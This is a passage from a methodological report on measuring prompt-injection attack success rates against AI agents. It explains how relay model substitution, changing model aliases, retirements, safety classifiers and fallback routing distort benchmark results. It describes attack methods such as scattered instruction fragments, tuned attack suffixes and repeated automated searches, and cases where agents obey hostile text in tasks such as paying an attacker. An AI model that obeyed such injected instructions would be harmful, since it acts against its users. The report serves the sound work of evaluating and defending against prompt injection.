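| TRAP | DeepSeek-R1, 43% | Llama 4 Maverick, 17% | 41% | 37% |

### Why the error can go either way

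Llama 4 Maverick is a weak agent that completed 22% of TRAP's ordinary tasks, compared with 67% for DeepSeek-R1. Secretly substituting it for DeepSeek-R1 would make DeepSeek-R1 look safer, because Maverick has a lower attack success rate. Substituting it for GPT-5 would make GPT-5 look slightly less safe, because GPT-5's rate is lower still.

The direction of the shift can also depend on the attack. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran several automated attacks against the same seven models. TAP, which searches for effective wording, succeeded 84.0% of the time against Ministral-3-14B and 8.6% of the time against Gemma-4-31B. Their own attack, which scatters fragments of the hostile instruction through a long text, succeeded 61.7% of the time against Ministral and 91.4% of the time against Gemma. If Ministral answered a quarter of the episodes in a test of Gemma, the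 observed rate would rise from 9% to 27% under TAP and fall from 91% to 84% under the other attack.

A tester therefore can't apply one correction to every result from a relay. The tester has to estimate the error separately for each attack, using that attack's success rates on the models the relay might have served.

### Refusals, failed calls and the denominator

The mixture formula assumes that every episode ends in a clear success or failure. Studies handle timeouts, refusals and unreadable tool calls differently, sometimes within one paper. For InjecAgent, Chen and colleagues excluded system errors and malformed outputs from the denominator. In a test of the coding agent Claude Code, they counted any run longer than 120 seconds as the agent ignoring the attack.

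Excluding unusable episodes changes the substitute's weight in the result. If a share $v_n$ of the named model's episodes and a share $v_s$ of the substitute's are usable, the substitute's weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\rho\,v_s}{(1-\rho)\,v_n + \rho\,v_s},$$

and $w$ replaces $\rho$ in the mixture formula. Suppose the substitute answers 20% of episodes but formats its tool calls so badly that the harness can use only a quarter of them. If all of the named model's episodes are usable, the substitute's weight falls to 5.9%. Most of the contamination drops out of the attack success rate and appears in the error log instead.

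Counting the unusable episodes as failed attacks lowers the measured success rate even when both models are equally vulnerable. If the true rate were 30% for each model, the observed rate would be 25.5%, because three-quarters of the substitute's episodes are unusable.

Excluding episodes can also increase the substitute's weight in the attack success rate. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which broke the AgentDojo harness because it requires immediate tool calls. Suppose a substitute that never asks for clarification answers 10% of all episodes, and a tester excludes every episode in which the model asked. If 40% of the named model's episodes remain, the substitute accounts for 22% of the denominator.

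A safeguard that blocks an episode counts in the formula as a substitute with an attack success rate of zero. If it blocked 20% of episodes at random, a 30% rate would fall to 24%. But safeguards are meant to block attacks, so the drop could be larger. If every blocked episode were one in which the attack would have succeeded, the rate would fall to 10%. *Learning to Inject* reports that its attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably lowered by an additional Amazon filter, because it reached the model through an OpenRouter route that included one.

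Testers can limit the confusion by publishing the number of episodes in each category and calculating the rate both ways. The two rates can differ greatly even when no model has been substituted. In TRAP, 639 of 3,780 runs reached the 35-step limit after the agent had encountered the hostile text. If none of those runs included a click on the attacker's link, excluding them would raise the average attack success rate from 25% to 30%.

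### When the model changes during an episode

A relay can also choose a model afresh for each request. If each request independently has probability $\rho$ of reaching the substitute, an episode of $m$ requests includes at least one substituted reply with probability

$$1-(1-\rho)^m.$$

At $\rho = 0.1$, a ten-request episode has a 65% chance of including at least one response from the substitute. This probability depends heavily on the routing pattern. At the same substitution rate, a relay that keeps one model for the whole episode would affect only 10% of episodes, while one that diverts exactly every tenth request would affect all of them.

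One substituted reply can be enough for an attack to succeed. Once the hostile text has entered the conversation, each later request gives the model another chance to obey. Suppose an episode has three such chances, and the probability of obeying at each is 2% for the named model and 40% for the substitute. With $\rho = 0.1$, the attack success rates are:

| What answers | Calculation | Attack success rate |
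|---|---|---|
| Named model only | $1-0.98^3$ | 5.9% |
| Substitute in 10% of whole episodes | $0.9 \times 5.9\% + 0.1 \times 78.4\%$ | 13.1% |
| Substitute in 10% of requests | $1-(0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.60)^3$ | 16.4% |

Substituting individual requests distorts the attack success rate more here than substituting whole episodes, because an attack needs only one obedient reply to succeed. A substitute that handles a whole episode often obeys more than once, but the episode still counts as one success. When the same number of substituted replies is spread over more episodes, fewer of the obedient ones fall in the same episode, so more episodes count as successes.

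The order reverses when an attack needs several obedient replies in a row, such as one to extract data and another to send it. Suppose the named model obeys each step with probability 30% and the substitute with probability 90%. At $\rho = 0.1$, whole-episode substitution raises the attack success rate from 9% to 16.2%, but per-request substitution raises it only to 13.0%, because the named model usually handles at least one of the two steps.

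Both examples rest on three independence assumptions:

- The relay routes each request without regard to earlier requests or to the content.
- For a given model, obeying at one chance does not affect the probability of obeying at the next.
- A model behaves the same whether it or another model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation.

Real agents and relays probably break all of these assumptions. A model that resists the hostile text once is likely to resist it again, so three chances help the attacker less than the formula implies. If the substitute starts the attacker's task, the named model will find the half-finished work in the conversation and may continue or stop. Some relays may save money by sending long requests to a cheaper model. Requests grow as the agent reads documents, including the one that contains the attack, so the substitution rate for requests containing the attack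 could be well above the average.

### Repeated attempts and automated searches

The same arithmetic applies when a test tries many versions of an attack and counts a case as a success if any attempt works. Lee and colleagues allow their search to run the agent up to 129 times on each case. Suppose the named model never obeys, and a substitute that obeys 40% of the time handles 2% of the runs. A test with one attempt per case would report an attack success rate of 0.8%. A search that used all 129 runs would report

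$$1-(1-0.02 \times 0.40)^{129} = 65\%.$$

The real figure would probably be lower, because the search stops early when its scores don't improve and the substitute may resist some cases however the prompt is worded. Even so, a substitution rate too small to matter in a single-attempt test could largely determine the result of a long search.

Repeating the successful attacks would expose much of this error. A tester can save the text of each one, run it several times through the official API, and publish the repeat success rate alongside the success rate from the original search. An attack that worked only because a different model answered should mostly fail when repeated.

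### Attacks tuned on the wrong model

If a model is substituted during the search, the team can also end up with attacks developed against the wrong model. How much this matters depends on how well those attacks work on the intended model.

In Korgul and colleagues' table of attack transfers between models, 88.8% of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 also succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of those that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 also succeeded against GPT-5. They conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

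The asymmetry is weaker evidence for this than it looks. TRAP uses a fixed set of attacks and does not tune them to any model. Of these attacks, 80 succeeded against GPT-5, 273 succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, and 71 succeeded against both. The two percentages had to differ because they express the same 71 attacks as a share of 80 and of 273. The overlap is still larger than chance would produce, since only about 35 attacks would have succeeded against both models if the successes were unrelated.

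By these counts, if a team thought it was selecting attacks against GPT-5 but the endpoint served DeepSeek-R1, it would keep 273 attacks, and 202 of them would fail against the real GPT-5. If the team thought it was testing DeepSeek-R1 but the endpoint served GPT-5, it would keep 80 attacks. Nearly all of them would work on DeepSeek-R1, but the team would have discarded 202 others that also work.

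Tuned attacks transfer less predictably. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to write short additions to an attack, rewarding it when the target model followed the attacker's instructions. They tuned these additions against GPT-5-nano, then tested them on other models. With one attacker goal and 16 banking tasks, the attack success rate was 45.0% on GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On eight task-goal pairs from all four AgentDojo settings, the rate was 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10.0% on GPT-5-nano itself.

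Eight pairs are too few for a firm estimate, but success rates ranging from 1.7% to 55.8% on one target suggest that no general correction for transferred attacks would be reliable. A team that learns it tuned its attacks on the wrong model should repeat the tuning on the right one. If it only reruns the old attacks, a low success rate could mean either that the right model is robust or that the attacks suit a different model.

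### How a useless defence can appear to work

Studies of defences compare an undefended run with a defended one. If a substituted model answers some of the requests in only one of those runs, the comparison can show an effect that the defence did not cause.

Suppose, using the InjecAgent rates again, that a team measures undefended GLM-5.1 through a relay that sends a quarter of the episodes to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and records an attack success rate of 49.9%. The team then adds a defence that does nothing. By this time the relay has stopped substituting, or the team has moved to the official API, so the rate falls to 34.7%. The team's paper would report that the defence prevented almost a third of successful attacks. With 248 cases in each run, the 15-point drop is about 3.5 times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test would support the false conclusion.

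For a useless defence, the apparent reduction is

$$(\rho_0-\rho_1)(q-p),$$

where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the substitution rates in the baseline and the defended run. If the relay had started substituting between the two runs, the same defence would appear to make attacks easier, and a real 15-point benefit would disappear. Such a change is plausible within the time that a study takes, since Wu and colleagues saw one relay's accuracy drop sharply between their two rounds of testing.

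The risk is greatest when a team takes its baseline from an earlier paper or runs it weeks before testing the defence. Running each case with and without the defence close together, in random order and through the same route, protects against changes over time. A relay that routes by prompt length could still distort the comparison, because a defence that adds text to the prompt could change which model answers.

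If the substitute answers the same share of requests with and without a defence, a useless defence no longer appears to have an effect, but substitution still distorts the measured effect of a defence that works. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar tested a protective instruction in the prompt on two open-weight models, with 156 attack episodes for each model and defence. The instruction reduced the share of episodes in which the model obeyed the attacker from 67% to 65% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 86% to 55% for Qwen2.5-7B. If the larger model had answered a quarter of the requests in both runs of a test of the smaller one, the defence would have appeared to lower the rate by 9 points, instead of the 2 measured on the smaller model alone.

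### Bounds when the substitute is unknown

Often a tester has no idea which model the substitute was, but can limit how many episodes it touched. Let $c$ be the largest plausible share of episodes in which a substitute answered at least one request. Attacks in those episodes might all have failed or all have succeeded. Solving the mixture formula for $p$ at these two extremes gives

$$\frac{R-c}{1-c} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{R}{1-c},$$

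with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%. For an observed rate of 30% and $c = 0.2$, the named model's true rate lies between 12.5% and 37.5%.

The limit $c$ applies to the share of episodes affected, but checking an endpoint will more likely give the share of requests substituted. If each episode contains $m$ requests, substituting a fraction $\rho$ of requests can affect at most a fraction $m\rho$ of episodes, whatever the routing pattern. With ten requests per episode, substituting 2% of requests can therefore affect up to 20% of episodes, which is enough to produce the 25-point range above.

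These bounds still assume that the affected episodes are no easier or harder to attack than the others. Without that assumption, the attacks in the affected episodes might all have failed against the named model or all have succeeded, so the true rate could lie between $R-c$ and $R+c$. In the example, the range widens to 10–50%.

A tester can narrow the range by running the same attacks on the most likely substitutes, such as cheaper models from the same developer. If the attack success rates on those models lie between 5% and 60%, the range shrinks from 12.5%–37.5% to 22.5%–36.3%. This relies on guessing the right candidates, and the audits found relays serving models from unrelated companies.

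A low observed attack success rate puts a tighter bound on the named model's rate than a high one does. If attacks succeed in 3% of episodes and a substitute handled at most 20% of the episodes, chosen at random, the named model's rate is at most 3.75%. Random substitution at this level can't produce a low overall rate when the named model is very vulnerable, because most of the episodes still come from the named model. A relay could produce one by diverting the episodes with the most effective attacks to the substitute.

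Sampling error widens the bounds further. If the 30% came from 200 episodes, its 95% interval is about 23.6% to 36.4%. Applying the lower bound to the bottom of that interval and the upper bound to the top gives a combined range of roughly 5% to 45%, which is too wide to rank most models.

### Comparison with sampling error and run-to-run variation

Whether a substitution rate matters depends partly on how noisy the test is. GLM-5.1's attack success rate of 34.7% on 248 InjecAgent cases has a 95% margin of error of 5.9 points. Substituting DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 25% of episodes would shift the rate by 15.2 points, well beyond that margin, while substituting it in 5% would shift the rate by 3 points, which is within it.

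The shift in attack success rate equals the published margin when the substitution rate is about 10%. For the same two models on AgentDojo, the rate is about 11%, and for DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5 on TRAP, it is between 8% and 9%. As a rough guide, in tests with a few hundred cases, a substitute this different from the named model produces an error as large as the published margin if it answers one episode in ten. A substitute closer to the named model would have to answer more episodes to produce the same error.

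Adding cases reduces sampling error but not substitution error, because the test still measures a mixture of models. With 10,000 cases instead of 248, the margin of error for GLM-5.1 would shrink to under one point, but if DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied a quarter of the answers, the rate would still move by 15 points.

Variation between repeated runs is another yardstick, especially for automated searches, which can find different attacks each time. Lee and colleagues ran two kinds of search three times each on four models, using the same 81 pairings of task and attacker goal. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 3.8 points for their own attack and from 1.9 to 5.8 points for the attack they compared it with. A standard deviation based on three runs can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and these figures exclude the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

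At the largest of those values, two single runs would typically differ by about 8 points (5.8 × √2). A 15-point gap between two laboratories would be less than twice that difference, too little to rule out chance. At 3.8 points, the same gap would be almost three times the expected difference. A paper that reports only one run of a search, as *IterInject* does, doesn't give readers the run-to-run variation they need to make this comparison.

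Close agreement between runs is not evidence that the right model answered. Korgul and colleagues repeated 120 of their tasks three times, and the attack success rates differed by less than 3%. All of their requests went through OpenRouter. A router that sent the same share of requests to the same substitute in each run would have produced equally consistent results.

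## Pinning the model version: aliases, snapshots and retired endpoints

A team that uses the developer's own API instead of a relay can still not know which model it is testing. The developer can change which weights a model name refers to between two runs, or during one. It can also withdraw the model, after which outsiders can no longer repeat the test.

### How a name leads to a version

A snapshot name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 should point to the same version until the provider retires it, while an alias such as Google's gemini-flash-latest moves to newer models.

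After a provider retires a model, a request under the old name may return an error or an answer from a successor. An error is better for a tester because a run full of failed requests is hard to miss, while a redirected request returns a normal answer and the episode finishes as usual. Episodes also finish as usual when a provider updates the model behind a name without retiring the name.

The table compares the rules published by OpenAI and Google with those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and DeepSeek's *Change Log*.

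| Service | Minimum notice | A request after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Six months for most models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | Error |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | Error |
| Google Gemini API | Two weeks for previews and "latest" aliases, no stated period for stable models | Error or redirect |
| DeepSeek API | No general rule in the change log | Sometimes a newer model |

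These periods are not guaranteed. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice, half the stated minimum, for its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, and did not state a reason in its list.

Undated model names at OpenAI and Anthropic may stop working when the snapshots behind them are retired. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether gpt-5-mini would keep working after its August 2025 snapshot shut down. OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for both names, 11 December 2026. Anthropic retired claude-sonnet-4-5 and its dated form together on 30 November.

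Cloud companies that resell these models add their own rules. On Microsoft's Azure, a customer creates a deployment, which is a named instance of a model, and sends requests to that name. The customer can have the deployment upgraded within two weeks of Microsoft choosing a new default version, have it upgraded on the old version's retirement date, or turn off automatic upgrades, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement. Microsoft upgrades all deployments of preview models regardless of this setting. A tester who inherits a colleague's deployment should check the setting before the first run, because the name in the code stays the same after an upgrade.

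### Names that came to mean another model

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the June version was less willing to answer sensitive questions. This comparison was possible because OpenAI offered both versions as snapshots. In 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October as the shutdown date for the June snapshot, so nobody can now rerun the comparison through the standard API.

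DeepSeek has changed the model behind a name far more often. Its log lists eleven changes to deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026, which took it from a version of DeepSeek-V2 to V4 Flash with reasoning switched off. Two of the changes were on 22 and 29 September 2025, so a study that called deepseek-chat from 20 to 30 September would have used three different models.

Some of these updates changed abilities that matter in an attack test. DeepSeek reported that the May 2024 version followed instructions in the system prompt better, which could strengthen a defence placed there. The March 2025 version made more accurate tool calls, which could help an agent complete the attacker's task.

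The changes also complicate audits of relays. Zhang and colleagues tested shadow APIs from September to December 2025, while DeepSeek was updating the official deepseek-chat. At one relay, the endpoint sold under that name most closely matched DeepSeek-V3-0324, which DeepSeek had served as deepseek-chat until August. The relay may have swapped the model deliberately, but a supplier that had not updated its copy would produce the same match.

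A version number in a model's name doesn't prevent the provider from changing the model behind it. DeepSeek introduced deepseek-v4-flash on 24 April 2026. On 31 July it put a new version behind the name, with the same architecture and size but new post-training, the stage that shapes how a model follows instructions. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. Anyone who then sent the *IterInject* attacks to deepseek-v4-flash would have tested a different model from the one in the paper. DeepSeek gives some versions dated labels, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, but tells customers to request that version as deepseek-flash, the same name they used before the update.

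Google has redirected model names that it had called stable. In July 2026 it used gemini-3.5-flash as the example of a stable name on its model page and recommended stable names for most finished products. On 8 October, according to Google's changelog, requests for gemini-3.5-flash began going to gemini-3.6-flash. That day Google also redirected gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, to gemini-3.8-flash. Google did not announce either redirect in an earlier changelog entry, though it may have emailed customers.

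Google's use of "shut down" can mislead a tester too. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines it as turning a model off completely, after which the endpoint is no longer available. But when Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, after eleven days' notice, it redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A harness that relied on an error to detect the shutdown would have kept running on the newer model.

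Relays can pass these redirects on to their own customers. According to NekroAgent's *Model Deprecations & Discontinuations & Redirections*, a notice from one relay, the relay keeps discontinued Gemini names available because Google redirects them, and it may start charging the new model's price without telling anyone.

### One model with several retirement dates

A model can disappear from one product while remaining available in another. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can sign in with either a ChatGPT account or an API key. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* that people who signed in through ChatGPT lost GPT-5.2 from the Codex model menu on 2 June 2026, while those with API keys kept it until the API shutdown. Two researchers running the same copy of Codex could therefore have had different models to choose from.

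According to a thread on OpenAI's forum, ChatGPT subscribers can no longer use GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, but OpenAI lists it as available through the API until 1 April 2027. A team that loses a model this way can continue with an API key. It should then rerun a sample of earlier episodes, because settings or safeguards may differ under the new login.

ChatGPT retires models on its own timetable. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 13 February 2026 as the date GPT-4o left ChatGPT, eleven months before the API shutdown of its last snapshots. The Decoder reported that the reasoning model o3 would leave ChatGPT on 26 August, while the API list gives 11 December as its shutdown date.

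A reseller can retire a snapshot before its developer does. Azure retired the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on 1 October 2026, according to the consultancy Private DevOps, while OpenAI's API keeps it until 14 January 2027. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service set their own retirement dates.

The team that published a result may still have access to a model that a team trying to reproduce it cannot use. Since 18 September 2026, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. Google says these models are not deprecated, but a laboratory that had never used them can't get access now, even to check a published result.

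### Pinning a version before the study starts

A tester can prevent most of these problems with a few steps before and during the run.

1. **Request the most specific name the provider accepts.** This is usually a dated snapshot. Anthropic's names from Claude Opus 4.6 onward carry no date, so the form of a name can't show whether it is fixed. The tester should look for a written undertaking from the provider and save a copy of that page.
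2. **Find the retirement date for the product in use.** OpenAI includes an optional shutdown date in the model list that its API returns, so a harness can check it automatically. Google lists the earliest possible date, and Anthropic gives a date before which it does not expect to retire an active model.
3. **Finish every condition that the paper will compare before that date.** The schedule should leave time for reruns. If Anthropic announces a retirement on the day a team submits its paper, the model could be gone 60 days later, possibly before the reviewers ask for another experiment.
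4. **Save the model name returned with each response.** This applies equally to the models that write attacks, grade results and simulate tools.
5. **Stop the run if the returned name changes.** The harness should keep the unexpected response for inspection and mark the episode as invalid, not as a failed attack.

Wu and Lim (2026) used a strict version of this procedure in *Decision Hijacking*. They tested prompt injection on Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions and reports a probability for each. They required every call in their main study to be answered by version 1.13.0 and treated a mismatch as a failure. They also logged each exact request and response. In experiments with repeated calls, they alternated between conditions across the 510 cases so that a change in the service would not affect only one condition.

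### What a snapshot and a returned name leave open

A snapshot fixes the weights, provided the provider serves it as promised. Safeguards, default settings, serving hosts and the rules for a valid request can still change. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting and two other sampling controls. A script that sets the temperature to zero would fail under that version even if the snapshot had not changed, and deleting the setting would alter the experiment. Testers should therefore record the API version as well as the model.

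Provider-hosted agents are harder to pin because the provider also controls the tools. In September 2026, Google replaced the May version of its Antigravity agent and renamed the file-writing tool from `write_file` to `write_to_file`. A test that counted successful attacks by looking for calls to `write_file` would report an attack success rate of 0% after the update.

A change in the returned model name is a good reason to stop, but an unchanged name is weak evidence that the model is the same, because whoever sends the response fills in the name. DeepSeek kept the request name deepseek-v4-flash through the July update, and Google's changelog does not specify which name a redirected response carries. At the end of a study, the tester should compare the dates in the log with the provider's changelog, even if every response carried the expected name.

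### When an alias moves halfway through a study

Suppose a team tests two defences on 300 attack cases, using an alias. It runs all the cases without a defence, then all of them with defence A, then all of them with defence B. Halfway through the 900 episodes, the provider moves the alias from a May version to a July version. The results in this invented example are:

| Condition | Cases 1–150 | Cases 151–300 | Overall |
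|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% (May) | 40% (May) | 40% |
| Defence A | 30% (May) | 18% (July) | 24% |
| Defence B | 18% (July) | 18% (July) | 18% |

Based on the last column, the team would report that both defences work and that B is better. If the API returns the dated version behind the alias, the team can see in the log that the model changed partway through, which undermines that conclusion. The responses, sorted by time, carry the May name up to a certain point and the July name afterwards. Any episode that contains both names is invalid.

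The team can still compare defence A with no defence on cases 1–150, where both ran on the May version. The difference is 10 points with a 95% margin of about 11, so A's benefit is uncertain. A and B performed equally well on cases 151–300, where both ran on the July version, so B's apparent advantage came from the model change.

B and the undefended agent never ran on the same model version, so no comparison between them is valid. The 22-point drop might be due to B, or the July version might resist these attacks without a defense.

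If a dated name still reaches the May version, the team can complete the study on it by rerunning defence A on cases 151–300 and defence B on all 300. If the May version is gone, the team must instead rerun all the undefended cases, and defence A on cases 1–150, on the July version. Either option takes 450 new episodes, but moving to July also means repeating any attack tuning done on the May version.

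If the evaluation had run each case under all three conditions before starting the next, the switch would have left two complete comparisons of 150 cases, one for each model version. The margins of error would have been wider than planned, but the change of model would not have favoured either defence.

If the API returns only the alias, the log doesn't show when the model version changed. The team then has to rely on the changelog, which usually gives the day of a change but not the hour, so the team should treat all episodes from that day as coming from an unknown version. An unannounced change would appear in neither the log nor the changelog, and the team could discover it only by testing the model's behaviour.

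### What remains when the model is gone

Several of the results described earlier are already beyond repetition through the developer's API, or soon will be.

| Result | Model | Access through the developer's API |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's new attacks, 81% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Retired 28 October 2025 |
| Inspect Evals' AgentDojo, 8.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Retired 19 February 2026 |
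| Dziemian and colleagues, 8.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Past users only since 18 September 2026 |
| Korgul and colleagues, 13% | GPT-5 | Shutdown date 11 December 2026 |
| Rashidi, 60% at the first position | GPT-4o-mini | Shutdown date 14 January 2027 |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Retirement date 22 January 2027 |

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving their weights and hopes to make past models available again eventually. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after shutting a model down, but neither option helps a reviewer who wants to rerun an experiment this month.

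If the original team saved complete transcripts, others can still rescore them with a stricter success test, a different denominator or a new judge, or check whether the agent ever opened the document that contained the attack. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge attacks on agents that use workplace software, then had GPT-5.4 rejudge a sample of 178 attempts. The two judges agreed on whether the attack had caused harm in 92.1% of them. GPT-5.4 alone found harm in 11 attempts, and Haiku alone found it in three. Switching to GPT-5.4 would therefore raise the measured rate of harm in this sample by 4.5 percentage points, without any new requests to the agent's model.

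Outsiders can't repeat that check on the benchmark's official scenarios, because Dingeto and Leeney give those who submit a model only overall rates, without transcripts, to keep the scenarios out of future training data. The benchmark also depends on Haiku 4.5 to write its attacks. Haiku 4.5 was still active in early December 2026, but Anthropic had ruled out retiring it only until October. After it is retired, the maintainers will need another model to write the attacks, and that change could cause differences between old and new results.

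Transcripts stored with a provider can disappear along with the model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation service and for prompts saved on its platform. A team that kept its system prompt or grading instructions only there would lose part of the experiment, so teams should keep local copies of everything.

Saved transcripts cannot show how a retired model would have responded to a new attack. If Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet before CAISI wrote its new attacks, the 11% success rate of the best standard attack would have remained the last measurement, and rescoring old transcripts could not have corrected it. Researchers also need access to the model to test new defences, try other settings, or add runs to reduce sampling error. They can try the saved attack texts on a successor, but this does not measure how the retired model would have responded.

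Open weights avoid this problem because a team can keep its own copy. It can also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if the weights do, so that others can confirm they have the same version. A hosting company may still withdraw its endpoint (DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice and then returns an error), but anyone with suitable hardware can run the saved weights elsewhere. The largest models need expensive machines, and results on an open model can't show how a proprietary one behaves. However, a study of proprietary models can also test an open-weight model under the same attacks, which gives later researchers at least one result they can reproduce and extend.

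## Fixing what surrounds the model: safeguards, fallbacks, hosts and settings

A team can pin a model snapshot, or keep its own copy of the weights, and still publish a misleading attack success rate. A filter may block the request that contains the hostile text, or a host may garble the tool call that would have paid the attacker. In both cases the attacker isn't paid and the harness records a failed attack, which makes the model appear to have resisted it.

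### One set of weights, two products

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is generally available and runs with classifiers, which are automated filters that can block requests about subjects such as hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers.

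Anthropic ran each test on either Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1 and noted which. In its summary of the prompt injection tests, it calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark. Most outside teams could repeat that test only on Fable 5.1, and they might get a different result even though the weights are the same. Fable's classifiers may stop episodes that Mythos would have completed if the attacker wants the agent to install malware, but they may never trigger if the attacker wants a bank transfer.

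Classifiers also differ between models. Anthropic says the classifiers for Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's.

### Blocked requests that look like resistance

A harness has to check for classifier refusals because they aren't returned as errors. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a declined request returns a successful response with `stop_reason` set to "refusal". Another field usually names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio".

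*Fallbacks*, a UK AI Security Institute manual page for the test framework Inspect, says that a refusal stops the agent unless the tester has set up retries. The episode then goes to scoring, where it typically gets zero, just like a genuine failure at the task. Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` option turns each refusal into an error instead. By default the first error ends the whole evaluation, so a tester who wants a complete run must also tell Inspect to continue after errors. `fail_on_refusal` also applies to LLM graders unless the tester exempts them.

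Anthropic's classifiers may decline a request for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply, even in tests that involve neither hacking nor biology. The wording that triggers them can be in a system prompt or a tool description. ReAct prompts contain a very similar instruction, to write a thought before each action, so an older ReAct harness might collect refusals from a newer Claude model that have nothing to do with the attack. Running the ordinary tasks without hostile text would reveal the problem, and rewording the prompt would fix it.

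The model can also refuse a request itself. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, these refusals carry the same stop reason as classifier blocks, and the category field identifies the classifier. Researchers should count model refusals and classifier blocks separately before concluding that the model resisted an attack.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when OpenAI flags API traffic to its most capable cyber models, it returns an error with the code `cyber_policy` and, above certain thresholds, temporarily removes access. If a customer does not send a separate safety identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. A laboratory that sends hundreds of hostile prompts under one account therefore risks losing access before it finishes the evaluation.

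Safeguards can also slow an episode down. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that a check may delay a response before releasing or withholding it. Under a 120-second limit like the one Chen and colleagues used for Claude Code, a long enough delay would count as the agent ignoring the attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a similar warning that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop long agent tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

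### When a second model finishes the episode

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that in early 2026 the company routed suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. API request logs showed which model responded, and the command-line version of Codex displayed a notice, at first only in a test release. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, one user describes a Codex session that suddenly slowed on 12 February. The user turned on logging and found gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 in the model field. This single account is unverified, but it fits OpenAI's description. A harness that saved only the text of each reply would not have recorded the switch.

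On Anthropic's API, fallback happens only if the customer sets the `fallbacks` parameter to "default" or to a list of up to three models. With "default", Anthropic chooses the fallback according to the type of refusal and may change its choices later, so a tester who needs fallback should name the model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 as permitted targets. Only a classifier refusal triggers the switch, so an overload or a rate limit on the requested model still produces an error.

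In the banking task, Fable 5.1 would answer the first request, which contains only the user's instruction. The second request includes the bill with the hostile text. If a classifier declines it, Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place and decides whether to pay the attacker. The response then shows the change in three places:

- the `model` field names Opus 4.8;
- a marker in the content records the handoff;
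- the usage record lists both attempts.

The third request is easier to misread because, for about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. No model has declined this request, so the response contains no handoff marker. A script that counts markers would therefore attribute the reply to Fable, although the `model` field and the usage record still identify Opus 4.8. The API may also try Fable again at any point.

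The fallback model starts with less information than the original model had. Opus 4.8 cannot read the hidden reasoning that Fable 5.1 produced earlier, so the API drops it. If that reasoning included a remark that the bill looked suspicious, the remark would not reach Opus. A fallback can also change the reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a mode that Claude Sonnet 5 lacks, and when a request using that mode falls back to Sonnet 5, Anthropic's current interface runs it with reasoning switched off.

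#### Four rates from the same weights

Fallback differs from the random substitution discussed earlier because a classifier chooses which episodes fall back. Suppose a test contains 500 attacks. The classifier flags 100 of them, and 48 of the other 400 succeed. The reported attack success rate then depends on what happens to the 100 flagged episodes.

| Set-up | Flagged episodes | Attack success rate |
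|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, refusals counted as failed attacks | 0 of 100 succeed | 9.6% |
| Safeguards on, refusals excluded | Left out | 12.0% |
| Safeguards on, with fallback | 30 of 100 succeed | 15.6% |
| Safeguards off | 20 of 100 succeed | 13.6% |

With these numbers, the protected product has a higher attack success rate than the unprotected model, because more of the flagged attacks succeed against the fallback than would have succeeded against the original model. Nobody has published such a comparison for Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, so the protected product's real rate could be higher or lower than the unprotected model's.

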